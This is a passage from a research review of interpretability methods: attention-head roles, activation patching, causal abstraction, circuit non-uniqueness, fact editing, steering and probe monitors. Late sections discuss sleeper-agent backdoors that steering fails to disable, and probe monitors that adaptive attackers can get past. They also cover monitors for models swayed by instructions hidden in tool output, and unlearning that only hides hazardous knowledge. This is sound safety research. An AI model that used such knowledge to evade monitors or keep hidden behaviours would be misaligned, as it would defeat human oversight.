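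The choice of text raises a further objection. In *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, testingthewaters (2026) argues that a theory is valuable for what it predicts in new situations, so Goodfire's choice of documents matters a great deal. The post calls for tests on patterns that a model must learn from the prompt, gibberish, tokens that make models behave oddly, system prompts, and attempts to get around safety training. It also proposes testing whether the explanation predicts the model's behaviour better than a simple baseline, just reading the prompt. Bolukbasi and colleagues raised the same problem about single neurons, but here it applies to a whole method, and the detection score against random text does not resolve it.

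### Heads with several jobs

Attention heads have been scrutinised less in this way, partly because it is harder to display what they do. In *HeadVis*, Luger, Kamath and colleagues (2026) built a tool to examine heads across a wide range of text and applied it to Claude Haiku 3.5, one of Anthropic's older models. They conclude that a head's behaviour across all text rarely matches what a narrow task suggests.

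Earlier work had found a head that helps the model track the length of a line of text by attending from one line break to the previous one. On ordinary text, the same head also connects the pieces into which the model splits long words, such as "interpret" and "ability", and years, such as "1" and "776". The head's queries, keys and outputs form separate clusters for the three behaviours, which suggests that they are distinct within the model, not only to a human observer. When the researchers tried every year in a fixed prompt, the head attended strongly only for years from 1000 to 1986, a limit that the earlier analysis had not revealed.

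Another head was known for picking the right answer to multiple-choice questions, but none of the texts that activated it most were multiple-choice questions. It also worked on sentiment labels and on dialogue between two speakers, apparently helping the model repeat something from the context by identifying what the model is about to mention. The original description of its role seems to have been too narrow. Luger and colleagues think the head has a single job, but they could not state it precisely enough to test.

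For a third head, the researchers did have a precise hypothesis, and it passed a controlled test. They wrote 185 sentences that each list five cities as belonging to one country, although one of the five is foreign. In 98% of the sentences, the head attended from the country's name more to the foreign city than to any of the country's own cities. The pattern was much less clear on ordinary text. In one passage about a trip to Zambia, the head attended from "Ivory" in "Ivory Coast" to the word "a", not because of the word itself but because an earlier head had written information about Zambia at that position. When the researchers replaced "Ivory Coast" with "Zambia", the attention weight fell from 0.87 to 0.08. The hypothesis correctly described part of what the head does, but the controlled test didn't measure how large a part.

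Most of this evidence comes from attention weights and changes to the text, not from ablations, so it shows more about where the heads attend than about how they affect the output.

Heads can also be polysemantic for a reason that doesn't apply to neurons. A neuron always adds a multiple of one vector, so its output alone doesn't show later components which of its triggers was present. A head's value vector often has 64 or 128 numbers, and its output can point in as many independent directions. The head can write information about years in one direction and about long words in another, and later components can distinguish the two without using the output of other heads. Ablating the whole head removes both. For such a head, the better unit would be a single behaviour, but Luger and colleagues know of no established way to split a head into its behaviours.

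### Roles found on one template

Patching on a single template can't detect these other functions, because it finds only what responds to the difference between the clean and corrupted prompts. Suppose someone had studied the line-length head with pairs of prompts that differ only in where a line breaks. Any years and long words would be the same in both prompts, so the results would not show how the head processes them. Patching would correctly show that the head affects line breaks, but calling it "the line-length head" would wrongly suggest that removing it would affect nothing else.

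The same doubt applies to the roles in the circuit for Mary and John. Wang and colleagues showed that certain heads in GPT-2 small move names in sentences of that kind, but calling a head a "name mover" makes a claim about what it does in general. Merullo and colleagues found most of the same heads at work when GPT-2 medium names colours, so some roles carry over to other tasks, but others do not. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) studied how models infer a rule from examples, and separated heads that support the right answer from "cancellers" that work against it. Both groups kept their roles when only the rule changed, and when Pythia 410M had to name the capitals of countries. Ablating the cancellers in the capitals task raised the right answer's logit by 0.14 or 0.23, but on antonyms one group of cancellers supported the right answer.

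The number of specialised heads probably varies between models and tasks. *Data-Efficient Adaptation of LLMs via Attention Head Reweighting* (2026) adjusted the strength of each head in a model to improve its performance on text classification. Two heads received large positive weights on every dataset, and disabling them lowered average accuracy on four datasets from 70.68% to 66.81%. Most of the other adjusted heads mattered for only one dataset. Results from just one of these datasets couldn't have distinguished the two kinds of head.

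Even a fixed rule for labelling heads by role gives somewhat unstable results. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) labelled heads in Pythia models by where they attend, for example to the previous token. The labels agreed for 77% to 87% of heads across different samples of prompts, and halving or doubling the thresholds changed 7% to 35% of the labels.

### Predicting the next intervention

Both sides of the dispute about neurons could accept a test based on written descriptions. Luger and colleagues note that, given a text description of a head, one could check it against every example in a dataset and find those that don't fit. The same check can be applied to neurons and learned features, and it can cover what a unit affects as well as what activates it.

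The description of the "John" neuron implies that ablating it should lower the logit for "John" in sentences about John Lennon or John Locke, if the neuron is active there, and should hardly affect "Paul". Someone who has never seen the results could write down these predictions, including their rough size, before anyone runs the model. A fair comparison would make such predictions for randomly chosen heads, neurons and autoencoder features, using descriptions of the same length and kinds of text that weren't used to write the descriptions. It would include weak activations, near misses such as Utah for Colorado, and random directions as a control. The predictions should also be more accurate than those of a person or model that sees only the prompt.

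If descriptions of neurons predicted these effects as well as descriptions of learned features, there would be little reason to accept an error term. If they predicted only the effects of the strongest activations, the choice between neurons and features would depend on the combined contribution of the weak ones. Goodfire's 2.9% suggests that weak activations contribute little to average loss in one model, but they could still have a large effect on a rare kind of text.

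## Does causal evidence single out one explanation?

A correct prediction about the "John" neuron would support one description of it, but a different description might have predicted the same result. Ablation alone doesn't show which description is right. Suppose a network adds three numbers, and removing one of its heads ruins the answers. The head might carry the first number, the sum of the first two, or the total, and removing it would ruin the answers in all three cases. The indirect effect, which Mueller and colleagues describe as one of the most common measures of a component's importance, has the same limit.

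### Swapping an intermediate sum

Atticus Geiger and colleagues developed causal abstraction to test claims about what a part of a network computes. The researcher first writes down an algorithm and states which part of the network should hold each of its intermediate values. The researcher then tests whether changing each part affects the network in the same way that changing the corresponding value affects the algorithm. If it does, according to *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), one is "licensed to claim" that the algorithm is a faithful interpretation of the network. *Causal Abstraction* proposes this theory as the foundation for mechanistic interpretability as a whole.

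The experiment is called an interchange intervention. It is activation patching with an answer predicted in advance. Pîslar, Magliacane and Geiger (2025), in *Combining Causal Models for More Accurate Abstractions of Neural Networks*, applied it to a version of GPT-2 small that they had trained to add three numbers, $X$, $Y$ and $Z$, each from 1 to 10. One hypothesis is that the model first computes $P = X + Y$ and then adds $Z$. A test could go like this:

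1. Run the model on a base input, 2 + 3 + 4. It answers 9.
2. Run it on a source input, 6 + 1 + 5, and save the activations at the place that should hold $P$.
3. Run the base input again with the saved activations in that place.
4. Compare the answer with the algorithm's. With $P$ taken from the source, the algorithm gives (6 + 1) + 4 = 11.

Other hypotheses about the same place predict other answers:

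| What the place holds | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|
| $X$ | 13 |
| $Y$ | 7 |
| $Z$ | 10 |
| $X + Y$ | 11 |
| $Y + Z$ | 8 |
| $X + Z$ | 14 |
| $X + Y + Z$, or all three numbers separately | 12 |

An ablation would show only that the answer is no longer 9.

Researchers repeat the swap for many pairs of inputs and report the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA), the share of swaps after which the network and the algorithm agree:

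$$\text{IIA} = \frac{1}{|D|} \sum_{(b,s) \in D} \mathbb{1}\bigl[\, N_{V \leftarrow V(s)}(b) = A_{P \leftarrow P(s)}(b) \,\bigr]$$

$D$ is the set of pairs of base input $b$ and source input $s$. $N$ is the network, $V$ the place in question, and $A$ the algorithm. The bracket equals 1 if the two answers match and 0 otherwise.

A network can answer every input correctly and still fail this test. *Inducing Causal Structure for Interpretable Neural Networks* (2021) contains an example with two true-or-false inputs and two intermediate values. The network is right on all four inputs, but 6 of the 32 possible swaps give the wrong result, so its IIA is 81.25%. A training update based on one of the failed swaps raised the IIA to 100% without changing the network's behaviour. A score can also be too high, because a part that does nothing passes whenever the swap shouldn't change the answer. *Causal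 Abstractions of Neural Networks* therefore focuses on swaps that do change the output.

Pîslar and colleagues looked for each quantity with distributed alignment search. *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023) describes how this method rotates activations so that a swap can target a quantity spread over many neurons. Up to layer 4, they could find $X$, $Y$ and $Z$ separately, so the model had apparently not added anything yet. By layer 11, they could find only the total. Between these layers, every hypothesis about a partial sum was only partly accurate. The most accurate was $X + Y$, probably because GPT-2 can attend to $X$ when it processes $Y$ but can't attend to $Z$, which comes later. Pîslar and colleagues conclude that the model represents different quantities for different inputs, and describe it with a combination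 of several simple algorithms.

The hypothesis that a place holds the total scored 100% at every layer, including those where the model had not yet added the numbers. As the last row of the table shows, swapping all three numbers gives the same answer as swapping their sum. A perfect score is therefore compatible with the layer holding either the three separate numbers or their sum.

Causal scrubbing, a related test that Chan and colleagues proposed in 2022, replaces activations with ones from other inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent and checks whether the behaviour persists. If a place in the network holds only $X + Y$, its activations for 2 + 3 should be interchangeable with those for 1 + 4.

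### Thousands of circuits for one logic gate

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025), Méloux, Portet and colleagues asked whether causal tests single out one explanation. They used networks small enough to search exhaustively. One had two hidden layers of three neurons each and computed XOR, which is 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1.

They first searched for circuits by deleting every possible combination of neurons and connections and keeping the sub-networks that still computed XOR perfectly. They found 85 circuits. For each one, they then looked for ways to read every neuron as a logic gate, consistently with the neurons before it. They found an average of 536 such readings per circuit, and 45,543 in total.

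Many explanations can fit the same network because a neuron's activation can take a range of values, while a logic gate outputs only 0 or 1, so someone has to choose the threshold that separates the two. In one network, a neuron computes "not both inputs" if the threshold is −0.003 and "neither input" if it is 0.321. Both readings fit the activations, but they lead to different explanations of what the later neurons compute.

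The researchers also worked in the other direction, starting from an algorithm and looking for groups of neurons that pass the interchange test perfectly. With only two candidate algorithms for XOR, they found 159 ways to place them in the first network. The number of explanations grew with the size of the network. The table gives the median number for networks with two and with five neurons per hidden layer, excluding networks where the search found none.

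| Neurons per hidden layer | Readings of circuits | Placements that pass the interchange test |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 38 | 8 |
| 5 | 910,000 | 3,700 |

Fewer than 2% of the networks had exactly one placement, and none had exactly one interpretation of a circuit. Choosing the smallest circuit didn't single out an explanation either. Training a network on several gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but only up to about four gates. In a larger network that distinguished handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

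These numbers are a problem for anyone looking for a single correct circuit, but they don't count equally against every causal test. Méloux and colleagues give detailed results for another XOR network, which had 59 perfect circuits with 114,230 readings. Of the 56 formulas for XOR that they tried, only four passed the interchange test, and those four had 12 placements in total. The comparison is rough because the two searches cover different kinds of explanation, but swapping values evidently rules out far more than deleting parts does.

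The four formulas are also similar to one another. All of them compute XOR from whether both inputs are 1 and whether at least one is. Two differ from each other only in which value they call 0 and which they call 1, and the other two add a redundant step. The placements differ in which neuron represents whether at least one input is 1, but in all 12, the second neuron in the first hidden layer represents whether both are. A researcher could state that neuron's role without knowing which of the 12 is right.

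Méloux and colleagues concede that large language models may behave differently from such tiny networks, but argue that someone would then have to show why the problem disappears at scale.

### A mapping that does the computation itself

Distributed alignment search restricts itself to rotations of the activations, but the definition of causal abstraction allows any invertible mapping. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that without a restriction one can align any algorithm for a task perfectly with any network that solves it. Their theorem has five assumptions:

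- The possible inputs are countable, as all finite texts are.
- Two different inputs never produce the same activations at any layer.
- At every layer, each possible output has some activations that would produce it.
- The network has enough neurons and layers to fit the algorithm's steps in order.
- The network solves the task.

The addition example shows why these are enough. Because the activations at a layer identify the input, a sufficiently complex mapping can compute $X + Y$ from them, even if the network never adds those two numbers. After a swap, the mapping has to turn its values back into activations. Some activations make the network answer 11, and the mapping can output those. The network then appears to follow the algorithm, although the mapping computed the sum.

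Sutter and colleagues prove that, ignoring rounding, the second assumption almost surely holds for transformers with random weights. The third assumption can fail in theory, though language models seem able to produce all their outputs in practice. The theorem shows only that a suitable mapping exists, not that anyone could find it from limited data.

They therefore trained mappings on Pythia models with 31 million to 410 million parameters. They used the task with two names and an algorithm whose single intermediate value recorded the order of the names. A complex non-linear mapping reached an IIA of 100% in models with random weights, which can't do the task. In the largest model, its score was nearly perfect throughout training, even though the model began to learn the task only after about 3,000 steps. Linear mappings had nearly perfect scores only once the model was fully trained, and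 their scores roughly followed the model's accuracy.

But the mapping's accuracy was low when the test sentences used different names from the training sentences. A mapping that works only for familiar names captures something about those names rather than how the model handles names in general. Some algorithms also didn't fit in practice. In a small network that compared pairs of inputs, accuracy for an algorithm that copied the first input stayed at around 50% with every type of mapping. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to a mapping with too little capacity.

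Researchers had the same argument about how powerful a probe should be. Tiago Pimentel, who argued in 2020 for using the best probe available, co-authored the new paper, which offers no principled way to trade a mapping's accuracy against its complexity.

Interventions on whole heads or single neurons largely avoid this objection, because they use the network's own parts and no trained mapping. In the small network that compared inputs, mappings restricted to individual neurons generally scored lowest. A researcher who looks only at single neurons may also miss values that the network spreads across many. Nor does restricting the analysis to single neurons resolve the problem raised by Méloux and colleagues, who found their rival explanations among ordinary neurons.

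### Explaining a network that has learned nothing

In 2009, researchers scanned a dead salmon's brain while showing it photographs of people in social situations, and found spots that seemed to respond to the people's emotions. They had deliberately left out the usual correction for running thousands of statistical tests at once. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) describes a similar demonstration with a BERT model whose weights were all random. The model processed 300 sentences from film reviews. At many places in the network, its average activations on each sentence correlated with whether the review was positive or negative. A probe also predicted which it was better than chance.

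Correcting for multiple tests removes the correlations, but the probe is harder to dismiss. Even a random network gives each word its own vector, so a probe can learn which vectors tend to occur in bad reviews. The paper therefore recommends running the same method on many randomised copies of a network and calculating

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of random copies that score at least as high}}{1 + \text{number of random copies}}$$

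With 100 copies, the smallest possible p-value is 1/101, or about 0.01. Adebayo and colleagues had used random weights to check saliency maps, but they did not apply this significance test.

Probes for sentiment did much better than guessing at every layer of a trained BERT, but no layer was statistically distinguishable from the random copies, although the later layers came closer. Probes for parts of speech did better than the random copies only in the middle layers. To test for the locations of places, the researchers kept the word vectors of Pythia 160M and randomised everything after them. The word vectors alone explained about 45% of the variation in latitude and longitude. The figure fell to about 38% after the random layers, while the last layers of the trained model did clearly better.

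These results show how much of a probe's score comes from the words themselves rather than from what the layers have learned to do with them. The other layers may still contain the information.

Sutter and colleagues' non-linear mappings would fail the same test. If the trained model and all the random ones reach 100%, $p$ is 1. But the test can't distinguish between the 12 placements for XOR, since all of them fit the trained network perfectly.

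### Too little constraint, or too many causes

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* argues that probes and saliency methods suffer from underspecification, meaning that many explanations fit the same observations, while causal methods suffer from overdetermination. A large network often has several mechanisms that are each enough to produce a behaviour, as in self-repair in language models, so experiments can find a real cause and still support incompatible accounts.

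In the OR model, where either of two heads is enough, suppose that A and B both copy an input $x$ of 0 or 1. A circuit with only A, only B, or both reproduces the network perfectly. Preferring the smallest circuit rules out the one with both heads, but no amount of data can decide between A and B because they are interchangeable.

One more intervention does distinguish the circuits. If A is set to 1 when $x$ is 0, the network outputs 1, but the circuit that contains only B predicts 0 because it leaves A out. Setting B to 1 rules out the circuit with only A in the same way, so only the circuit with both remains.

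The remedy for underspecification is to allow fewer explanations, for example by using simpler probes. For overdetermination, it is to use more varied interventions, which can only reduce the number of explanations that fit perfectly. The interventions to add are obvious in this example, but nobody knows them in advance for a language model, where a backup may be active only on some prompts.

### Circuits that depend on the experiment

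A circuit found in a language model may also change with details of the experiment. The faithfulness of the circuit for Mary and John depended on the type of ablation, and the ranking of its heads depended on the corrupted prompt. Joshi and colleagues cite 2024 work by Miller and others as evidence that a circuit can pass on the prompts used to test it but be brittle on others. Méloux, Portet and Peyrard studied how much circuits found with a gradient-based method vary, and the *Dead Salmons* paper cites them for the finding that circuits depend on minor experimental choices.

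Such variation can have two causes. The sample of prompts may be too small, in which case adding prompts will make the search return a consistent circuit. Or several circuits may fit about equally well, so that small choices decide which one the search returns. More data won't help in that case, but repeating the search on different samples will reveal the alternatives. If a paper reports only one circuit, readers can't tell which cause applies.

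### What survives without a unique explanation

Defenders of causal methods can accept most of this and narrow their claims. They can restrict the mappings, compare the results with randomised networks, and report how much an accuracy score or a circuit varies between samples. Researchers usually report IIA as a single number, although it comes from a limited sample of swaps and often from a search with a random element. These steps need not take much compute. Twenty randomised copies are enough to get $p$ below 0.05, and some controls, such as rotating the residual stream at random, need only one run of the model.

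Joshi and colleagues ask researchers to state the exact quantity they want to know, the interventions that would measure it, and the explanations that those interventions can't tell apart. They compare those explanations to a magnetised and an unmagnetised iron filing, which look and weigh the same but can be told apart with a magnet. Similarly, a claim about a head holds relative to the interventions tried so far.

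Several kinds of causal claim still hold under this standard. The average effect of a given patch on a given set of prompts is the same whichever explanation is correct. A researcher can report that replacing one head's output lowers the logit for "she" by a certain amount without knowing what else the head does. Causal tests can also rule out explanations. In the XOR network, 52 of the 56 formulas failed because no placement among the network's neurons passed the test. A failure in distributed alignment search is weaker evidence, since the search may have missed a good mapping. Researchers can also assert what all the remaining explanations share, such as the role of the second neuron in the XOR network, but only relative to the rivals considered.

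To support the claim that a head computes a particular thing, a researcher would have to write down rival accounts and find an intervention for which they predict different answers. Wang and colleagues did this for one step of their circuit when they tested whether the S-inhibition heads pass on the repeated name or its position. A fuller test would fix the permitted mappings in advance, use names not used to fit them, and include randomised models. It would also let other researchers propose rival accounts, because the people who found a circuit are unlikely to think of every alternative.

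Some rival explanations may predict the same result for every intervention that anyone can perform. Méloux and colleagues compare this to classical mechanics, whose Lagrangian and Hamiltonian versions describe the world in different terms but predict the same measurements. A pragmatist would use whichever explanation is more convenient. Someone who believes the network runs one true algorithm would still want to know which it is, but could not find out through more interventions.

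## Which methods work better for editing, steering and detection?

On the pragmatic view, people study a model's internals to get something done, such as correcting a wrong answer, stopping the model from assuming that nurses are women, or catching a user who wants help with a cyberattack. A method is good if it does the job better than the alternatives, including ones that ignore the internals, such as rewriting the prompt.

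Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains why Anthropic's interpretability team has moved in this direction. The team used to focus mainly on breaking models into interpretable components and describing how these work together. It now favours research that could help with safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. Newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so their written output may reveal less about what they are doing. Investigators need to work out what these models are doing, and why models have already taken unwanted actions, before a complete account of the mechanism is available.

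Joshi and colleagues reply that a method that succeeds on a measurable proxy may not work under new conditions, and that causal inference can help specify when it should. A pragmatist can accept this and still ask whether causal knowledge improves results in practice. The answer differs between editing, steering and detection.

### Where a fact is and where to change it

Suppose a developer wants a model to complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Paris" instead of "Seattle", without retraining it. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (Meng et al., 2022) first looks for where the model stores the fact. Its method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising that uses random noise as the corruption. It adds the noise to the vectors of the subject's tokens, here "The Space Needle", then restores the clean activation at one token and layer and measures how far the probability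 of "Seattle" recovers.

In practice, researchers usually restore a block of neighbouring layers. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (Hase, Bansal and colleagues, 2023) gives an example in which the probability of "Seattle" is 0.923 in the normal run and 0.001 with noise. If restoring one block raised it to 0.4, the tracing effect would be about 43% of the gap between those two probabilities.

The effects, averaged over many facts, were largest in early to middle MLP layers. Meng and colleagues therefore designed ROME, an editing method that changes the output matrix of a single MLP so that the subject leads to the new answer. In GPT-J, which has 6 billion parameters, ROME edits layer 6 by default.

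ROME works well, but Hase and colleagues asked whether tracing a particular fact shows which layer to edit for that fact. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completes correctly, edited each at nine different layers, and scored the edits by

$$\text{rewrite score} = \frac{p_{\text{after}} - p_{\text{before}}}{1 - p_{\text{before}}}$$

where $p$ is the probability of the new answer. At layer 6, the correlation between the tracing effect and the rewrite score was −0.13, and at most layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in the scores. Adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

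This is partly because nearly all the edits succeeded. ROME's average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to predict. But this can't be the whole explanation. Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these experiments, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most when the edit had to work on the same kind of noisy prompt that tracing uses.

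The residual stream may explain why an edit can work at many layers. If five layers each add 1 to the logit for "Seattle", an edit that adds 8 to the logit for "Paris" will outweigh them wherever it enters the stream, provided that later layers pass it on. Hase and colleagues offer a similar hypothesis: "Many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." They find this surprising because later layers usually depend on getting the right information from earlier ones.

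Causal tracing may still have found the right layers, because it measures which activations bring back the old answer, whereas editing depends on which weights can be changed to produce a new one. Tracing also highlighted the last token of the subject, and ROME works better there than at other tokens. The experiments covered whole MLP layers, so they don't show whether patching single heads or neurons would be a better guide to where to edit. Zhang and Nanda found that the noise and the blocks of layers used in tracing can distort its results, although Hase and colleagues got similar results when they localised facts by setting activations to zero.

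The experiments undermine the common practice of confirming a localisation by editing the suggested place and checking that the behaviour changes. For many of the 652 facts, tracing pointed to layers outside the range that ROME and related methods usually edit, yet edits within that range still worked. A successful edit is therefore weak evidence that the fact was stored where the edit was made.

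### Knowledge neurons

In *Knowledge Neurons in Pretrained Transformers* (2022), Dai and colleagues looked for facts in single neurons. They used integrated gradients to score BERT's MLP neurons as the model filled in the missing word of a factual sentence, and kept neurons that scored highly across differently worded prompts for the same fact. Suppressing these "knowledge neurons" made the right answer less likely, and amplifying them made it more likely. Hase and colleagues point out that such a test alone doesn't show whether changing other parts of the model would have worked as well.

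Niu and colleagues, in *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (2024), doubt that these neurons store knowledge. They found that the same editing methods could change grammatical choices, such as whether a determiner agrees with its noun, and that edited facts often failed to carry over to reworded or reversed statements. For example, after an edit that changes a country's capital to another city, the model might not name that country when asked what the city is the capital of. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLP weights store complex patterns that do not amount to knowledge.

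The causal effect holds despite this criticism, since a neuron that raises the logit for "Paris" after certain words does so whatever we call its contents. But the edit's failure to carry over to other prompts is a practical fault, and a test limited to the original prompt would miss it. The idea that a fact depends on a few neurons also looks doubtful in newer models, where Shone and Dunlap usually had to change many neurons to make the model get a fact wrong.

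Knowledge of the mechanism matters more when the aim is to delete information. In the toy example, an edit could subtract 8 from the logit for "Seattle" and leave all five original contributions in place. The model would stop giving the answer, but anything that disabled the edit could bring it back. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, examined public models that others had trained to forget hazardous cybersecurity material. Most of the methods appeared to hide the knowledge instead of removing it, and comparing the neurons before and after training helped show how. Someone looking only at the models' lower test scores could have thought the knowledge was gone.

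### Getting a model to mention yoga

Steering changes a model's activations while it runs, without changing its weights. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (Bhalla, Srinivas and colleagues, 2024) compared several steering methods in four models, from GPT-2 small to Llama 3 8B. The tests used ten topics, such as yoga, coffee and San Francisco, and 210 open-ended prompts, such as the beginning of a sentence about a favourite colour. An intervention succeeded if its target topic appeared in the continuation. Llama 3.1 8B also rated each continuation's coherence, and its ratings correlated well with human ratings (0.71 to 0.94, depending on the model that wrote the text).

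Each method had its own way of adding the topic:

- The logit lens multiplies an activation from the middle of the model by the unembedding matrix, which gives a score for every token in the vocabulary. The researchers raised the score for "yoga" and converted the scores back into an activation. The tuned lens does the same but first applies a learned linear transformation.
- For a sparse autoencoder, they raised the activation of a feature labelled with the topic.
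- For a probe, they added a multiple of its weights to the activation.
- For a steering vector, they added a multiple of the difference between average activations on sentences with and without the topic.

The lenses did best overall. Interventions with the logit lens succeeded about 50% of the time, and those with the tuned lens about 60%, while the text stayed nearly as coherent as normal. The other methods generally lost more coherence for the same success and needed larger changes to the activations, although a set of directions trained with labels rivalled the lenses on Gemma 2 2B. All the probes steered poorly, although they classified their test sentences with 100% accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues attribute the poor steering to accidental patterns in the training sentences. Some autoencoder features had misleading labels, so a feature labelled as coffee might actually respond to beans.

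The topics favoured the lenses, because success meant producing particular words and a lens has a score for every token. Counting words also makes steering look more useful than it is, since a continuation can contain the right word and still make little sense. In one of the better continuations from an autoencoder, the speaker said the coolest wildlife they had ever spotted was a yoga class in a tree. On harder targets, such as religious language or replying in French, no method that changed the activations worked consistently. Asking the model to discuss the topic gave a better balance of success and coherence than any of these methods, and it doesn't require access to the weights.

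Single neurons can also steer a model, by adding a multiple of a neuron's output vector to the residual stream, which requires no training. Shone and Dunlap chose neurons by what activates them and what they add to the output, and found that these neurons steered about as well as trained methods. But strong pushes can have odd results. Neuron Persona Library's *What Qwen3-8B says it is when one neuron is pushed* pushed each of the model's 442,368 neurons up and down and asked the model who it was. In 34,220 of the 884,736 replies (3.9%), the model said it was someone or something other than an AI, such as a smallpox virus.

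The strongest of these pushes added a vector 1.25 times the typical length of the residual stream. The replies therefore show what the neuron's direction can do when it dominates the stream, which may differ from what the neuron does in normal use. The replies were also somewhat unstable. When 580 clear cases were rerun with only the other prompts in the batch changed, 536 came out the same.

A direction that is good for detection may be useless for steering. Earlier work found that a simple probe built from six questions could detect "sleeper agents", models with a hidden behaviour, or backdoor, that a trigger sets off. In *Ghost Hunt*, Harabor, Ye and colleagues (2026) built a direction from the same six questions and tried to use it to switch off the backdoors in 16 models. It worked no better than random directions. A direction built from the trigger did better, but someone who downloads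 a suspicious model wouldn't know the trigger. The researchers also warn that multiple-choice tests can miss the damage that steering does to a model's written answers.

### Probes as monitors

A probe can work as a monitor even if changing the activations it reads has no effect on the model's behavior, as long as its output stays correlated in use with what it is meant to detect.

In *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) used probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. The probes read activations that the monitored model already computes, so they add almost no computation. The best probes made about as few errors as a separate language model that reads every prompt, and cost less than one ten-thousandth as much to run. Google has since deployed such probes in Gemini.

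The probes first had to cope with long prompts. A simple linear probe scores each token and takes the average:

$$f = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{j=1}^{n} w \cdot x_j$$

Suppose each token of a harmful request scores 5, each harmless token scores −1, and the probe raises an alarm when the average score is above 0. A prompt with ten tokens of each kind averages 2, so the probe catches it. If the same ten harmful tokens appear in a 10,000-token document whose other tokens are harmless, the average is −0.994 and the probe misses them. Kramár and colleagues fixed much of this problem by having the probe use its highest-scoring tokens, or the highest average over a short window, instead of averaging over the whole prompt. Training on long prompts would also have helped, but it would have taken more than ten times the resources.

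A combined system uses the probe's classification when its score is very low or very high, and sends only uncertain cases to a language model. Sending 8% of cases to the language model gave a lower error rate than either the probe or the language model alone, though the error bars are wide. Shifts to jailbreaks and multi-turn conversations still caused problems, and the new designs did little against attackers who adapt their prompts to get past the monitor.

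Probes can still work under some shifts. *Legible Failures* (2026) studied models that mix up which item in a prompt goes with which. Without retraining, a probe detected these errors better than the model's own confidence did in all six models tested, even with new vocabulary, new filler text or a different amount of interfering material. When the probe's answer differed from the model's, pushing the activation towards the probe's answer raised accuracy in all eight models tested.

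Probes need labelled examples, which may not exist for a new kind of harm, but neurons can be chosen by their descriptions without any. Shone and Dunlap found that neurons chosen this way generally detected harmful text better than a search for keywords or similar passages, though usually less well than trained classifiers. A neuron is therefore a reasonable first detector while someone collects examples for a probe. The case for autoencoder features is weaker when labels are available. Researchers at Anthropic reported in 2024 that classifiers for bioweapons content could do well with these features, but that raw activations were a strong and simpler alternative.

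### What a monitor detects

Good detection doesn't show that a monitor reads the process behind the behaviour. Oldfield, Im and colleagues (2026) tested this in *How Much Do Activation Monitors Benefit from Original Model Computations?* with models that changed their answer because of a user's hint or an instruction hidden in a tool's output. The monitor, a small set of extra weights that read the activations from the whole conversation, had to recognise such cases after the model had answered.

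The researchers trained some monitors on the model's original activations and others on its activations when it reprocessed the conversation with different wording, formatting or opening instructions. The table gives the AUC for predicting what the model had done in the original run. The last row is a baseline based only on the difference between the logits of the two possible answers.

| What the monitor used | Qwen3 14B | Qwen3 32B | Gemma 4 12B | Gemma 4 31B |
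|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original activations | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.97 |
| Same conversation, new initial instructions | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Same text, as a single message | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Paraphrased conversation | 0.88 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Gap between the two logits | 0.92 | 0.96 | 0.93 | 0.95 |

The original activations gave the best results in every model, but beat the strongest alternative by at most 0.014. Most of the information needed for monitoring was evidently available from the text and from how the model processes similar text. The original activations helped more when a paraphrase would have changed the model's behaviour. Reading the text is least reliable in these cases, so the small average difference may understate the value of the original activations.

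Running a probe in a live service also takes some engineering, and *Undercurrent* (2026) describes software for doing it. Servers process pieces of many users' requests in a single pass, so the software has to work out which activations belong to which user. Some probes can stop an answer as the model writes it, so the operator must decide what happens if the probe fails or takes too long.

### What each method costs

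Most of the methods, including gradients and patching, need access to the weights. They differ more in their other requirements and in how they fail. The table shows how much compute patching takes in GPT-2 small for one pair of prompts and one direction.

| Method | What else it needs | Cost | What it returns | How it typically misleads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | One prompt, and a baseline for some methods | One forward and one backward pass, or up to a few hundred for integrated gradients | A score for each token | Users apply a score to a change it doesn't describe |
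| Probe | Labelled examples | One forward pass per example, then almost nothing | A prediction and, if linear, a direction | It relies on a correlated property or on information the model doesn't use |
| Logit lens | Nothing | One matrix multiplication | A score for each token in the vocabulary | It misses anything that single tokens can't express |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large body of text and labels for the features | Training a second network | A list of active features | Labels are wrong, or the error term matters |
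| Neurons chosen by description | A description of each neuron | No training, but many runs to write the descriptions | Detectors and steering directions | Descriptions miss a neuron's other roles |
| Activation patching | Matched prompts | Two ordinary runs, plus 144 for all heads or 36,864 for all neurons | The measured effect of each replacement | Backups hide an effect, or it holds only for one template |
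| Attribution patching | Matched prompts and gradients | Two forward passes and one backward pass | An estimated effect for every component | Estimates fail when later layers respond non-linearly |

The number of runs needed for patching grows quickly with the number of neurons and prompts. Patching every neuron of GPT-2 small on 300 pairs of prompts would take about 11 million runs. The library of neuron personas needed almost 1.9 million replies for a single question, because its makers replaced incoherent replies with new ones generated using weaker pushes. Joshi and colleagues note that people may also have to read and label the outputs, which can cost more than the computing.

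### When a causal check is worth its price

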